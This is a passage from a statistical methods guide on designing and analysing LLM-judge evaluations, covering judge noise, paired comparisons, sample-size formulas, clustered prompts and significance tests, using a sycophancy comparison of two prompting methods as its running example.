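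For self-interest, the judge accounted for 2% to 16% of the variation and the target models' randomness for 73% to 96%. The rest came from differences in the effect between questions. The judge's share was highest where almost all answers were aligned and there was little other variation.

On these figures, a second judge call would have improved precision only slightly. Halving the judge's part of the variance would have reduced the total variance by 1% to 8% and the standard error by at most about 4%. In the comparison where the judge accounted for 16% of the variance, the minimum detectable difference would have fallen from 3.2 points to about 3.1.

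Other studies also find more variation in the answers than in repeated scoring. Kaplan's earlier study attributes 8% of the variation to the judge for one target model and 12% for the other. These figures seem to count the noise of one rating, although each score combines three. Including all three would raise them to roughly 14% and 18%, so most of the variation would still come from other sources. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which uses a panel of three judge models, found that collecting new answers changed the scores more than rerunning the judges did, and recommends spending on more answers.

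Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, found that when two models answer the same questions, the randomness of their answers usually adds more variation to the comparison than the choice of questions does. Averaging several answers to each question can therefore make the comparison much more precise. On HumanEval, a set of 164 programming problems, averaging typically reduces the standard error of the difference between two models' scores from about 4 points to between 1 and 2.

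### What the evaluation can detect and rule out

Kaplan calculates the minimum detectable difference as 2.8 standard errors, which corresponds to 80% power in a two-sided test at the 5% level. The results for three comparisons that found little or no change in self-interest, in percentage points, were:

| Comparison | Self-interest | Accepting oversight | Harmful requests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, reasoning on: 75% against 0% harmful | 3.2 | 5.7 | 14.7 |
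| Qwen, reasoning off: 25% against 0% harmful | 8.0 | 8.7 | 21.7 |
| Llama: 0% harmful against unmodified | 10.8 | 11.3 | 19.6 |

With the same 30 self-interest questions, the smallest detectable change was about 3 points when 95% of the answers were aligned, but 6.5 to 11 points when 85% or 63% were, because labels vary less near the ends of the scale. However, a model that is already 95% aligned has little room to improve. With the 35 harmful requests, the smallest detectable change was 11 to 23 points.

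The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of questions, so halving the minimum detectable difference requires four times as many questions. To detect a difference of 5 points on the noisier models, Kaplan would need between 50 and 140 questions, where the upper figure is 30 × (10.8/5)². The next section gives the general sample-size formula.

The equivalence bound also depends on the observed result, because it is the smallest range around zero that contains the whole 90% confidence interval. The interval is 90% because the researcher runs two tests at the 5% level, one for a difference beyond each end of the range.

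With reasoning on, the 75% version of Qwen was 1.2 points less aligned than the 0% version, with a 90% interval from −2.9 to +0.9. The equivalence bound is therefore 2.9 points. With reasoning off, the 25% version was 4.7 points less aligned, with an interval from −9.2 to +0.3 and a bound of 9.2. Neither comparison found a significant change, but only the first is good evidence that any change in the answers was small. Its 2.9-point bound does not include the variation between servers, which was up to 3 points.

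Kaplan calculated these bounds after the experiments. A claim that two conditions are equivalent is stronger if the researcher fixes the acceptable difference in advance, because they then can't choose a limit to fit the result. Kaplan's earlier study did this with a limit of 0.3 points on its seven-point scale. A compressed model was well within that limit, with a difference of 0.01 and a 95% interval from −0.10 to 0.12.

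### When repeated calls miss most of the judge's error

A small judge share in Kaplan's accounting means only that call noise is low, because rescoring the same answers cannot reveal persistent judge error.

Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, also varied the judge model and the wording of its instructions. Three judge models scored 141 chatbot answers for safety. Disagreements involving the choice of judge accounted for 73% of the variance of the overall score, while variation between repeated calls accounted for less than 0.5%. In Messing's safety and political-ideology examples, the usual standard errors were 53% to 70% too small, so the corrected ones were about two to three times as large.

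More data can make the usual interval more misleading. Using human comparisons from Chatbot Arena, Messing checked how often a 95% interval from one judge and one wording contained the average over three judges and five wordings. Coverage was reasonable with 100 comparisons but only 78% with 2,000, because the interval had narrowed around the result from that one judge and wording.

Messing's and Kaplan's figures are compatible because the studies estimate different things. Messing wants a score that would hold with other judges and wordings, while Kaplan compares two conditions using one fixed judge. If a strict judge lowers the scores of methods A and B equally, the difference between them stays the same, so Messing's correction would be too large for the comparison.

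But judges can also disagree about the difference. In *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026), five models answered 80 questions and scored one another's answers from 1 to 10. Llama 3.3 70B scored 1.42 points higher than Qwen 2.5 7B when Gemini 3 Flash was the judge, but 0.15 points lower when Qwen was the judge. Two calls to Qwen would probably have given similar scores and so not revealed the problem. Judges may disagree less about two prompting methods for the same target model than about two different models, but a researcher can check this only by using another judge.

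A researcher can use several judges without making more calls. Zhu and colleagues propose rotating the judges so that each scores an equal share of the answers. With five calls per question, a single judge and the full panel chose different top models in 51% of simulated evaluations, compared with 20% for the rotation and the full panel. To compare A and B, the researcher should send both answers to each prompt to the same judge, so that differences in strictness cancel.

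### When stricter instructions turn differences into ties

Low call noise can also come from a judge that fails to respond to real differences. In *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention*, Zhao, Wang and Chen (2026) studied instructions meant to stop judges from favouring answers that merely display citations. They wrote 100 pairs of answers with the same correct conclusion. In each pair, one answer gave all the supporting evidence, while the other displayed citations but omitted or weakened a necessary step. Two human annotators both preferred the complete answer in 91 pairs.

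The table shows how often each judge chose the complete answer under increasingly strict instructions. Nearly all the other verdicts were ties.

| Instructions to the judge | GPT-5.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | DeepSeek V4-Flash |
|---|---|---|---|
| Choose the better answer | 100% | 100% | 99.5% |
| Ignore citation formatting | 99% | 91% | 82.5% |
| Put correctness first, with completeness as a tiebreaker | 99% | 71.5% | 79% |
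| Call a tie if both conclusions are correct and the same | 2% | 11% | 15% |

The result in the last row is expected because its instructions require a tie. The row above it matters more for ordinary evaluations. Its instructions allowed the judge to use completeness as a tiebreaker, yet Claude called a tie in 28.5% of the comparisons. When one answer was plainly wrong, the judges still chose the correct one at least 93% of the time, so a positive control made only of obvious errors would not have revealed the loss.

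*LLM Judges Have Dark Current* shows that a judge can pass a null test and fail a positive control. Under strict instructions, Qwen 2.5 32B correctly called a tie for all 102 pairs of identical answers. But on pairs with a known better answer, it chose that answer only 59% of the time, compared with 82% under neutral instructions. It called 67 ties in 204 verdicts on these pairs, up from 1 under neutral instructions. Two other judge models lost less than 3 percentage points on the same questions, so the effect of strict instructions depends on the judge.

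The same problem can occur with yes/no labels. A judge told to flag only unmistakable sycophancy may label every mild case "no". Its two calls will then agree more often and the judge will account for a smaller share of the variation, but the evaluation will miss any improvement in the mild cases.

### Running the checks on 40 prompts

To run a null test on the running example, the researcher collects a second answer to each of the 40 prompts under method A and has the judge label it once. Suppose the result is:

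| Two samples of method A | Second sample sycophantic | Second sample not sycophantic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First sample sycophantic | 8 | 4 | 12 |
| First sample not sycophantic | 3 | 25 | 28 |
| Total | 11 | 29 | 40 |

The rates are 30% and 27.5%, and the 95% interval for the difference runs from about −10 to +15 points. It includes zero, as it should, but with 40 prompts the test would usually miss a fault that shifted the scores by 10 points.

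The number of discordant prompts is more informative. Two samples of A receive different labels on 7 prompts, almost as many as the 8 on which A and B differ. So most of the differences between A and B could be due to chance.

The null test also lets the researcher split the variance of the A–B difference on a single prompt, calculated earlier as 0.198, into its sources. Call noise accounts for 0.075, or 38%. The difference between the two samples of A has a variance of 0.174. Subtracting call noise from this leaves 0.099, or 50% of the total, for the randomness of the target model's answers, if B's answers vary as much as A's. The remaining 12% comes from differences in the effect between prompts. All these shares are rough estimates.

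The judge's share is much larger than in Kaplan's study because 7.5% of the labels change on a second call, compared with 1.5% there. A second call is therefore worth more here, but it is still the least effective of three ways to use 80 extra judge calls:

| Use of 80 extra judge calls | Standard error | Minimum detectable difference |
|---|---|---|
| None | 7.0 points | 20 points |
| A second call on every answer | 6.3 points | 18 points |
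| A second answer to every prompt under A and B | 5.3 points | 15 points |
| 40 new prompts | 5.0 points | 14 points |

Collecting second answers under both methods also provides a null test for each. Zhao and colleagues' cost figures imply a price of about $3.50 per 1,000 single calls to GPT-5.5 on their short answers. At that price, the 40 judge calls for a null test of A would cost 14 cents and the 80 for both methods 28 cents, plus the cost of the new answers.

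A positive control takes more work. The researcher could replace 4, 8 or 16 of the non-sycophantic answers in the second sample of A with sycophantic ones, including mild cases that people have checked. Replacing 8 raises the true rate by 20 points. If the judge has a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90%, the measured rate should rise by about 15 points on average, which the evaluation would often fail to detect. Replacing 16 should raise the measured rate by about 30 points, which the evaluation would usually detect. A much smaller rise would suggest that the judge misses the milder cases.

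In the original comparison, B's measured sycophancy rate was 5 points lower than A's. The 90% interval for the difference runs from 7 points higher to 17 points lower, so the equivalence bound is 17 points. The result is compatible with B cutting A's measured sycophancy by more than half, and also with B increasing it.

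## How many test prompts are needed to detect a small difference?

Detecting a 5-point difference between two prompting methods with 80% power takes about 620 test prompts if the methods receive different labels on a fifth of the prompts, as in the running example. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 3,900. Both figures assume that the two methods answer the same prompts and no prompt is a close copy of another.

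### Why both methods should answer the same prompts

If methods A and B were given different sets of prompts, B could look better simply because its set happened to contain fewer prompts that invite flattery. When both methods answer the same prompts, much of this variation cancels, because a prompt that invites flattery usually does so under both methods.

The variance of a difference shows how much cancels:

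variance of (A − B) = variance of A + variance of B − 2 × covariance of A and B

The covariance measures how much the two labels vary together across prompts. In the running example, A's labels have a variance of 0.30 × 0.70 = 0.21 and B's have a variance of 0.25 × 0.75 = 0.1875. Both methods are sycophantic on 7 of the 40 prompts, or 17.5%. If the labels were unrelated, the expected share would be 0.30 × 0.25 = 0.075, or 7.5%. The covariance is the difference, 0.175 − 0.075 = 0.10.

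With separate prompts, the covariance would be zero and the variance of the difference would be 0.3975, compared with 0.1975 for shared prompts. The number of prompts needed is proportional to this variance, so sharing them roughly halves the number needed for each method. The researcher also writes one set of prompts instead of two.

For yes/no labels there is a quicker way to the same result. Code a sycophantic answer as 1 and any other as 0. The difference on a prompt is then +1 if only A is sycophantic, −1 if only B is, and 0 if the labels match. Let D be the share of discordant prompts and d the average difference. The squared difference is 1 on every discordant prompt and 0 on the rest, so it averages D. Since a variance is the average square minus the square of the average:

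variance of the difference on one prompt = D − d²

In the running example this is 0.20 − 0.05², or 0.1975 again.

Pairing reduces the number of questions needed by about as much on real tests. *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation* (Kotawala, 2026) made 40 comparisons among five language models on four public benchmarks. In the median comparison, the unpaired calculation required 2.15 times as many questions as the paired one.

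### Miller's formula

The standard error of the average difference is the square root of the variance divided by the number of prompts. A result is significant at the 5% level if it lies more than 1.96 standard errors from zero. For 80% power, four out of five repeated evaluations must pass that threshold, so the true difference has to be 0.84 standard errors beyond it. The minimum detectable difference is therefore 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors, the multiple that Kaplan used.

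Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, turned this relationship into a sample-size formula that allows for several answers to each prompt:

n = (z_α/2 + z_β)² × (ω² + σ_A²/K_A + σ_B²/K_B) / d²

- n is the number of independent test prompts.
- z_α/2 is the number of standard errors that significance requires. At a significance level α of 5%, it is 1.96.
- z_β sets the power. β is the probability of missing a real difference, and z_β is 0.84 when β is 20%.
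- ω² is the variance of the difference between the methods from prompt to prompt, after averaging over endless answers to each prompt.
- σ_A² and σ_B² are the variances of a single score around its long-run average for the same prompt, under A and under B.
- K_A and K_B are the numbers of answers that the researcher collects to each prompt under A and under B.
- d is the smallest difference that the researcher wants to detect.

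At the usual two-sided 5% significance level and 80% power, the first factor is (1.96 + 0.84)², or about 7.85. For 90% power it is 10.5, which raises the number of prompts needed by a third.

Miller's main example has an arithmetic slip. The aim is to detect a 3-point difference between two models whose expected scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions and correlate at 0.5. Miller sets ω², the variance of the difference between those scores, at 1/9 and arrives at 969 questions, which supports the paper's advice that new evaluations contain at least 1,000. But a correlation of 0.5 halves this variance from 1/6 to 1/12, and the formula then gives about 730 questions. The formula is sound, and later studies have measured the quantities in it, adapted it to yes/no labels and tested its predictions.

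### The yes/no version

With one yes/no label per prompt and method, the second bracket in Miller's formula is simply the variance of the observed differences, D − d². At 5% significance and 80% power this gives:

n = 7.85 × (D − d²) / d²

The table shows the number of prompts for three differences and several values of D:

| Share of discordant prompts | 2 points | 5 points | 10 points |
|---|---|---|---|
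| Lowest possible (D = d) | 380 | 150 | 70 |
| 10% | 1,950 | 310 | 70 |
| 20% | 3,900 | 620 | 150 |
| 40% | 7,800 | 1,250 | 310 |

The running example has 40 prompts, fewer than any entry in the table. Halving the difference quadruples the number of prompts needed, except in the first row, where D shrinks along with d.

That row describes a method that improves some answers and makes none worse. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) gives an example from a comparison of AI agents on 60 tasks per benchmark. It reports that the comparison would have only a 7.9% chance of detecting a method that fixed 5% of the tasks, and would need 157 tasks for 80% power. However, two samples of a chatbot's answers rarely differ in one direction only. When the previous section's null test compared method A with itself, the labels differed on 17.5% of the prompts, so D is unlikely to be far below 17.5% when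 A is compared with B using single answers.

D varies between comparisons, so a value from one study may not suit another. *Where Do Reported Long-Video QA Gains Come From?* (2026) tested several ways of helping models answer questions about videos. Adding evidence to the input changed whether the answer was right on only 2.5% to 7.5% of the questions, far fewer than changing which video frames the model saw. A gain of 3.0 points from added evidence therefore had stronger statistical support than a gain of 3.5 points from frame selection on the same number of questions.

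A researcher can estimate D from a pilot, but the estimate will be rough if the pilot is small. With 8 discordant prompts out of 40, the 95% interval for D is about 10% to 35%, so the number of prompts needed to detect a 5-point difference ranges from about 320 to 1,100. Without a pilot, it may help to use Wang's rule of thumb that, on many tests, the variance of the difference between two models of similar accuracy is close to p(1 − p), where p is the accuracy. For A's sycophancy rate of 30%, the rule gives 0.21, close to the 0.1975 in the running example.

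The value of d should be the smallest difference that would matter in practice, not the difference observed in the pilot. With 40 prompts, the observed difference could easily be twice the true one or have the wrong sign.

For ratings, the variance of the per-prompt differences replaces D − d². Kaplan used such a figure to plan the study of cheaper ways to run a model. The per-prompt differences between two samples of the same model's answers had a standard deviation of 0.94 points on the seven-point scale. Detecting a change of 0.3 points would then take 7.85 × 0.94²/0.3², or about 77 prompts, and detecting 0.1 points would take about 690. These are minimums, because comparing two samples of one model leaves out any variation between prompts in the effect of a change.

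The formula relies on a normal approximation, which works well in large samples. Kotawala took three pairs of models that differed by 6 to 10 points, drew sets of questions of the size given by the formula, and tested each set for a difference. In 1,000 draws per pair, between 79.6% and 82.7% of the tests were significant, against a target of 80%. The approximation is less reliable when there are few discordant prompts, and exact tests are better in that case.

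### What judge error adds

The differences in the table are measured ones. As explained earlier, a judge with a sensitivity of 85% and a specificity of 90% shrinks every true difference by a quarter. If 20% of the prompts are discordant in the judge's labels, the researcher needs the following numbers:

| True difference | Expected measured difference | Prompts needed |
|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 1.5 points | 7,000 |
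| 5 points | 3.75 points | 1,100 |
| 10 points | 7.5 points | 270 |

If the judge shrinks differences to 75% of their true size, the number of prompts needed rises by a factor of about 1/0.75², or 1.8. If it shrank them by half, the number would quadruple. Calling the same judge a second time on every answer would reduce the number of prompts needed to detect a true difference of 5 points from 1,100 to about 900, but it would not correct the shrinkage.

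This calculation works only if the judge is equally accurate under both methods.

### Ways to spend a budget

Instead of writing more prompts, the researcher can collect more answers to each prompt or call the judge more often on each answer. The variance of the difference on one prompt then becomes:

between-prompt variation + (answer variation + call noise / calls per answer) / answers per prompt

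In the running example, these three components are roughly 0.023, 0.099 and 0.075, as estimated in the previous section. Between-prompt variation here means how much the effect of switching from A to B varies across prompts, which is Miller's ω². The table shows the requirements for detecting a measured difference of 5 points. Answers per prompt are for each method, and the last two columns combine both methods.

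| Answers per prompt | Calls per answer | Prompts | Total answers | Total judge calls |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 620 | 1,240 | 1,240 |
| 1 | 2 | 500 | 1,000 | 2,000 |
| 2 | 1 | 350 | 1,400 | 1,400 |
| 2 | 2 | 290 | 1,150 | 2,300 |
| 5 | 1 | 180 | 1,800 | 1,800 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 70 | Unlimited | Unlimited |

A second judge call per answer reduces the number of prompts needed by 120 but adds about 760 judge calls. A second answer to each prompt under each method reduces it by 270 and adds about 160 answers and 160 judge calls. The second answer saves more prompts because the judge scores each answer separately, so averaging the scores reduces the effect of both variation between answers and noise between judge calls.

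Neither kind of repetition removes the variation between prompts, so the test would still need about 70 prompts even with unlimited answers to each. The estimate of 0.023 behind this number is very uncertain. It comes from comparing 8 discordant prompts between A and B with 7 between two samples of A. If the true value were 0.10, the test would need more than 300 prompts, even with unlimited answers.

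If writing new prompts takes no effort, the best use of a fixed number of answers is to collect one per prompt. *Language Model Maps for Prompt-Response Distributions via Log-Likelihood Vectors* (2026) derives this rule for a different statistic, but the same reasoning applies here. Adding new prompts averages out every source of variation, including the variation between prompts, which remains when the same prompts are asked again.

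Good prompts do cost something, though, because someone has to write and check them. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, give a formula for the best number of answers in that case. Adapted to a comparison of two methods, it is:

answers per prompt = √[(answer variation + call noise) / between-prompt variation × cost of a prompt / cost of a pair of judged answers]

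In the running example, the first ratio is about 7.5. If one prompt costs as much as five pairs of judged answers, the researcher should collect about six answers per prompt under each method. If the between-prompt variation were 0.10 instead of 0.023, the best number would be about two. A pilot needs at least two answers per prompt to estimate these components, and Zhou and colleagues found that two or three were enough for a useful estimate.

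Messing tested three ways of allocating a budget on MMLU, a multiple-choice benchmark with an answer key. The first was to ask each question three times, the second was to ask as many different questions as possible once, and the third was to use a pilot to decide between more questions, more repeats and new wordings of the instructions. Asking each question three times gave errors 1.6 to 2.4 times as large as those from the pilot-guided plan. The second plan stopped improving when there were no new questions left. The pilot-guided plan then added new wordings, and its error eventually fell to half that of the second plan.

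Spreading repeated judge calls evenly across answers also wastes calls if only a few answers get unstable verdicts. *LLM-as-Judge on a Budget* (Saha, Wagde and Kveton, 2026) proposes a method that estimates how much each answer's scores vary and makes more calls for the answers whose scores vary most. On two datasets, this reduced the largest error in any answer's score compared with splitting the same number of calls evenly. The method was designed to score every answer accurately. If it is used to compare two prompting methods, it cannot save more prompts than removing call noise altogether, which would lower the number needed in the running example from 620 to about 385.

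### Do answers or prompts vary more?

Repeated answers help more when answer variation is large relative to prompt variation. Wang compared many thousands of pairs of models and found that answer variation is usually the larger of the two in paired comparisons. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error due to the choice of questions was typically less than half of that due to the randomness of the answers.

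The gap was wider when Wang compared two closely related models, which were versions of one coding model from two training runs with the same starting point. The standard error from the choice of questions was only a sixth of that from the randomness of the answers. Averaging 36 answers to each question would therefore cut the total standard error to about a quarter of its original size. Two prompting methods applied to one target model are also closely related, so a similar pattern is plausible.

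Zhou and colleagues seem to find the opposite. They had 16 models solve 99 programming problems five times each, and calculated that even unlimited attempts per problem would narrow the confidence interval for the median model's score by only 14%. On average, a model passed all five attempts or failed all five on about 80% of the problems.

This is partly because they studied the scores of single models. Variation in difficulty between problems adds to the variance of one model's score, but much of it cancels in the difference between two models that do poorly on the same problems. In the running example, unlimited answers would reduce the standard error of A's sycophancy rate by about 24% and that of the difference between A and B by about 66%.

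Temperature also matters. Zhou and colleagues used a fairly low temperature of 0.3 for most of their models. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, Wang found that the choice of questions contributed more variation at a temperature of 0.2 and the randomness of the answers contributed more at 0.8. The total variation was about the same at both temperatures.

Lowering the target model's temperature is no substitute for collecting more answers. Miller illustrates this with a true/false test on which the model's chance of being right is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across questions. At temperature zero, the model always answers correctly on questions where that chance was above one half and always fails on the rest. This removes the randomness in the answers but triples the variance between questions, from 1/12 to 1/4. A single answer per question is exactly as informative as before, and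 averaging further answers no longer helps. The researcher is also now studying the model at a setting its users may never encounter.

All of Wang's data come from tests with right and wrong answers, and Wang notes that the findings may not carry over to other evaluations. Wang also did not adjust for related questions. Kaplan's figures for self-interest are consistent with Wang's findings, but they cover only two target models.

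### Paraphrases and templates

The formulas count independent prompts. If the researcher wrote 10 scenarios and had a language model paraphrase each one three times, the 40 resulting prompts would form 10 clusters, groups whose results tend to be alike. The usual correction is the design effect:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1) × ρ

Here m is the number of prompts per cluster and ρ is the correlation between results within a cluster. The effective number of independent prompts is the total number of prompts divided by the design effect. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) shows that even a weak correlation matters in large clusters. With ρ at 0.1, the design effect is 1.9 for clusters of 10 and 3.4 for clusters of 25. With clusters of 25, 1,000 prompts therefore carry as much information as about 290 independent ones.

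Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured how shared templates affect the variation in scores on school mathematics problems generated by changing the names and numbers in each template. Scores on 100 problems from 100 different templates had a standard deviation of 2.7 points across draws of problems. With 10 variants of each of 10 templates, the standard deviation was 9.2 points. Confidence intervals calculated without accounting for shared templates contained the true score 51% of the time instead of 95%.

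The loss is usually smaller when the researcher compares two methods, because ρ then refers to the differences between them. Four paraphrases of a scenario may all lead to flattery, but this affects A and B alike. Answer variation and call noise differ from one paraphrase to the next, so only the between-prompt part of the variance can be correlated. In the running example, that part is 12% of the variance of the difference, so ρ is at most about 0.12. At worst, 40 prompts from 10 scenarios would be worth about 30 independent prompts for comparing A with B, but only about 15 for estimating A's own rate. Collecting several answers to each prompt raises ρ, because it reduces the uncorrelated part of the variance.

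A small ρ can matter if a method helps mainly on certain topics. Kotawala compared neighbouring models in a ranking on MMLU-Pro, a test with 12,032 questions in 14 subjects. One pair differed by 6.6 points, which 432 independent questions would have been enough to detect. But because the gap was concentrated in certain subjects (ρ = 0.036) and each subject contained about 860 questions, the corrected requirement was 13,621 questions, more than the test contains. This correction is appropriate for a claim about all subjects of this kind, but not for one about only these 14.

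In *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models*, a report for the US standards agency NIST, Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues (2026) similarly distinguish a model's accuracy on a particular benchmark from its accuracy on the wider population of questions that the benchmark represents. Collecting enough repeated answers to the 40 prompts would establish which method is less sycophantic on those prompts, but showing that method B reduces sycophancy in general takes more prompts.

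Repeated answers to the same prompt also form a cluster. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026), a study of harmful behaviour after fine-tuning, treats a prompt, its paraphrases and all the answers to them as one unit, which reduces its 195 prompt identifiers to 75 units. The running example should likewise count as 40 prompts, not 80 answers or 160 judge calls.

Sometimes nobody knows which prompts belong together, for example when a language model wrote them all in response to one request. *Correcting Prompt Dependence in LLM Benchmarks* (2025) groups prompts by similarity of meaning and estimates the number of groups from the data. On the benchmarks it examines, the effective number of independent prompts was lower than the total number of prompts.

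The most common remedy after a test has been run is to resample whole clusters when calculating the confidence interval, but this works poorly with few clusters. In Qiu's experiment, 95% intervals calculated this way contained the true score 85% of the time with 10 templates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the intervals contained the true score 53% of the time with tasks from two repositories and never with tasks from one. Writing 40 different scenarios is better than writing four versions of each of 10 scenarios, because it avoids this problem.

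### A shortcut that halves the number

Many sample-size calculators handle only two separate groups. Kotawala shows that multiplying their output by 1 minus the correlation between the two methods' labels, to adapt it to shared prompts, can give half the correct number of prompts.

Kotawala's example compares two models that answer 65% and 60% of the questions correctly, with a correlation of 0.30 between their scores. Detecting this difference requires 1,028 questions. A formula from Jacob Cohen's 1988 textbook on power analysis gives 736, and multiplying this by 0.70 (one minus the correlation) gives 515. This is too low because the formula accounts for the variance of only one model's score, while the difference between the scores includes the variance of both. In the running example, the same shortcut gives 310 prompts instead of 620, which would reduce the power from 80% to about 51%.

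Kotawala reports the same fault in the program G\*Power and in `pwr.2p.test`, a function in the statistical language R. However, the R function's standard code includes both variances and returns about 1,470 per group for this example, so multiplying by 1 minus the correlation gives the right answer. Users can check any calculator by entering 65% and 60% for two separate groups at 80% power. They can multiply a result of about 1,470 per group directly, but they need to double a result of about 735 first.

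Two of the tools Kotawala tested avoid the error. The function `NormalIndPower` in the Python library statsmodels gives 1,471 per group, or 1,030 after the adjustment. Kotawala's own package, llm-power, calculates the paired requirement directly and gives 1,028. The version of Miller's formula given above is paired, because it includes the covariance between the two models, although Kotawala describes the formula as unpaired.

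*evalci* (Chandrahas, 2026) presents a Python library with paired significance tests and confidence intervals that account for clustering. Its quick power calculation assumes that the two methods are tested on separate groups of prompts, so it would give about 1,250 prompts per method in the running example, twice the number needed. The library's simulation option is the better choice for shared prompts because it can account for correlation between the two sets of results. *How Many Samples Do We Need?* (Basile, Sarvazyan and González, 2026) describes the sk-power library, which also uses simulation and estimates minimum detectable differences.

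A biased judge can produce false differences even when the sample size is correct. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* (2026) presents evalstats, a package that uses a set of human labels to correct the judge's scores before testing for differences. In a simulated study of four groups with no true difference, the uncorrected scores led to a false finding every time. With the correction, this happened in 3.7% of 300 runs.

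## What can an evaluation with fewer than a hundred prompts show?

An evaluation with fewer than a hundred prompts can detect a large difference between two prompting methods, and one confirmed case proves that a behaviour occurs. An evaluation this small usually cannot detect a difference of a few percentage points or rule out a behaviour that appears in 1% or 2% of answers.

### Five improvements against three

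In the running example, method B does better than method A on 5 prompts and worse on 3. The coin-toss calculation that gave this split its p-value is the exact version of McNemar's test, also called the sign test, which uses only the 8 discordant prompts. *Instability Floors* (2026), a study of bias in medical AI agents, explains that this version is valid even with only one answer per prompt and method. In full, the calculation is:

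p = 2 × (1 + 8 + 28 + 56) / 2⁸ = 0.73

The numbers in brackets are how many ways eight tosses can give zero, one, two or three heads, and doubling their sum includes equally uneven splits in the other direction. The kappa of 0.81 between the two judge calls measures how consistently the judge labels the 80 answers. It doesn't measure whether a split of 5 to 3 is due to chance.

Even a judge that agrees closely with people can produce false findings. *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports a simulation in which a biased judge led to false findings about 37% of the time, although its kappa with human labels was 0.81.

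If all the discordant prompts favour the same method, the p-value is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ, where n is their number. Five give 0.063 and six give 0.031, so a result below 0.05 requires at least six discordant prompts, all in one direction. With more of them, a few can go the other way:

| Discordant prompts | Least uneven split with exact p below 0.05 | Same for the mid-p test |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | none | 5 to 0 |
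| 6 | 6 to 0 | 6 to 0 |
| 8 | 8 to 0 | 7 to 1 |
| 10 | 9 to 1 | 9 to 1 |
| 12 | 10 to 2 | 10 to 2 |
| 20 | 15 to 5 | 15 to 5 |

The mid-p test is a less strict version of the exact McNemar test. It subtracts the probability of the observed split from the exact p-value. *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (Fagerland, Lydersen and Laake, 2013) gives the example of 21 children tested for a lung problem before and after a transplant. Seven developed the problem and one lost it. The exact p-value is 0.070 and the mid-p value is 0.039.

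Fagerland and colleagues calculated how often each test gives a false finding in 9,595 scenarios with 10 to 100 pairs. A test at the 5% level should do so at most 5% of the time. The exact test averaged 2.0%, and only 0.9% with 30 pairs or fewer, so it is stricter than necessary and loses power as a result. The mid-p test averaged 3.5% and never exceeded 5%. Fagerland and colleagues therefore advise against ever using the exact test. Researchers still use it, for example to compare three prompts for classifying documents in *Data Quality in RVL-CDIP* (2026). Either choice is defensible if the researcher makes it before seeing the labels. In the running example, the mid-p value is 0.51, so the choice does not change the conclusion.

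A result near zero can also hide real effects. If B reduces flattery about business plans and increases it about poems, the two changes may cancel out in the count, as *Instability Floors* points out.

### What 40 prompts can detect

Solving the sample-size formula from the previous section for the difference gives:

minimum detectable difference = √[7.85 × D / (n + 7.85)]

If 20% of the prompts are discordant (D = 20%), the result is 18 points with 40 prompts and 12 points with 100. The earlier figure was 20 points rather than 18 because it used the standard error at the observed difference, which is slightly larger.

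If the true difference is 5 points, the running example has about 11% power under the normal approximation. Adding up the probabilities of all significant splits gives about 9% power for the mid-p test and 5% for the exact test, so a researcher who used the exact test would miss a real 5-point improvement about 19 times out of 20.

*How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results* reports an experiment on choosing a prompt with a small evaluation. A small model sorted 120 support tickets with known correct categories under each of eight prompts. Repeated random draws of 20 tickets then served as small evaluations. The prompt that scored best on the 20 tickets was an inferior one in 43% of draws. Intervals adjusted for the 28 pairwise comparisons ruled out the worst prompt in only 3% of draws. With 80 tickets they ruled it out in 97%, though most of the other prompts were still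 hard to tell apart.

### Why a significant result would be exaggerated

Low power also inflates the differences that reach significance. The standard error in the running example is 7 points, so a difference must be at least about 14 points (1.96 × 7) to be significant. If the true difference is 5 points, any significant estimate is at least 2.7 times that size.

Gelman and Carlin (2014), in *Beyond Power Calculations*, propose calculating two quantities for this problem. The exaggeration ratio is the average size of the significant estimates divided by the true effect. The sign error rate is the share of significant estimates that point in the wrong direction. For 40 prompts with 20% discordant, the normal approximation gives:

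| True difference | Power | Exaggeration ratio | Wrong direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 points | 6% | 8.3 | 21% |
| 5 points | 11% | 3.4 | 3% |
| 10 points | 31% | 1.8 | 0.1% |
| 15 points | 61% | 1.3 | almost never |

If many researchers ran this evaluation where the true difference was 5 points and published only their significant results, the published differences would average about 17 points in size.

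Gelman and Carlin's example is a survey of 2,972 people in which the most attractive parents had 56% girls and the others 48% (p = 0.015). But other research on sex ratios rarely finds differences above 1 percentage point. If the true difference were 1 point, a significant result from a study of this size would overstate it eightfold on average and would have the wrong sign 19% of the time.

The calculation depends on a plausible value for the true difference, which has to come from outside the study because the observed difference may be exaggerated. There may be little outside evidence for a new prompting method, so it makes sense to try several values, as in the table.

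Gelman later wrote in *More on my paper with John Carlin* (2016) that he would not typically use the method himself, because he does not want to summarise results by their significance. Lakens (2025), in *Type S and M errors as rhetorical tool*, found this surprising, since the original article recommends the calculation both before and after a study. The arithmetic is not in dispute, though, and applies whenever people use significance to decide which results to report.

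### Counting judge calls as observations

The running example has 40 prompts, two methods and two judge calls per answer, which gives 160 labels. A standard test that treats these as 160 independent observations is inappropriate, because both methods answer the same prompts and the judge labels each answer twice.

Suppose A had given 12 sycophantic answers and B 6, with B better on 8 prompts and worse on 2, and the judge had returned the same verdicts on both calls. The exact McNemar test gives p = 0.11. If the researcher counts every call, A has 24 sycophantic labels out of 80 and B has 12 out of 80. A standard test for two separate groups then gives p = 0.02, and the researcher reports an improvement. The second call only repeated the first call's verdicts, so it added no information, but the test treated its 80 labels as new answers.

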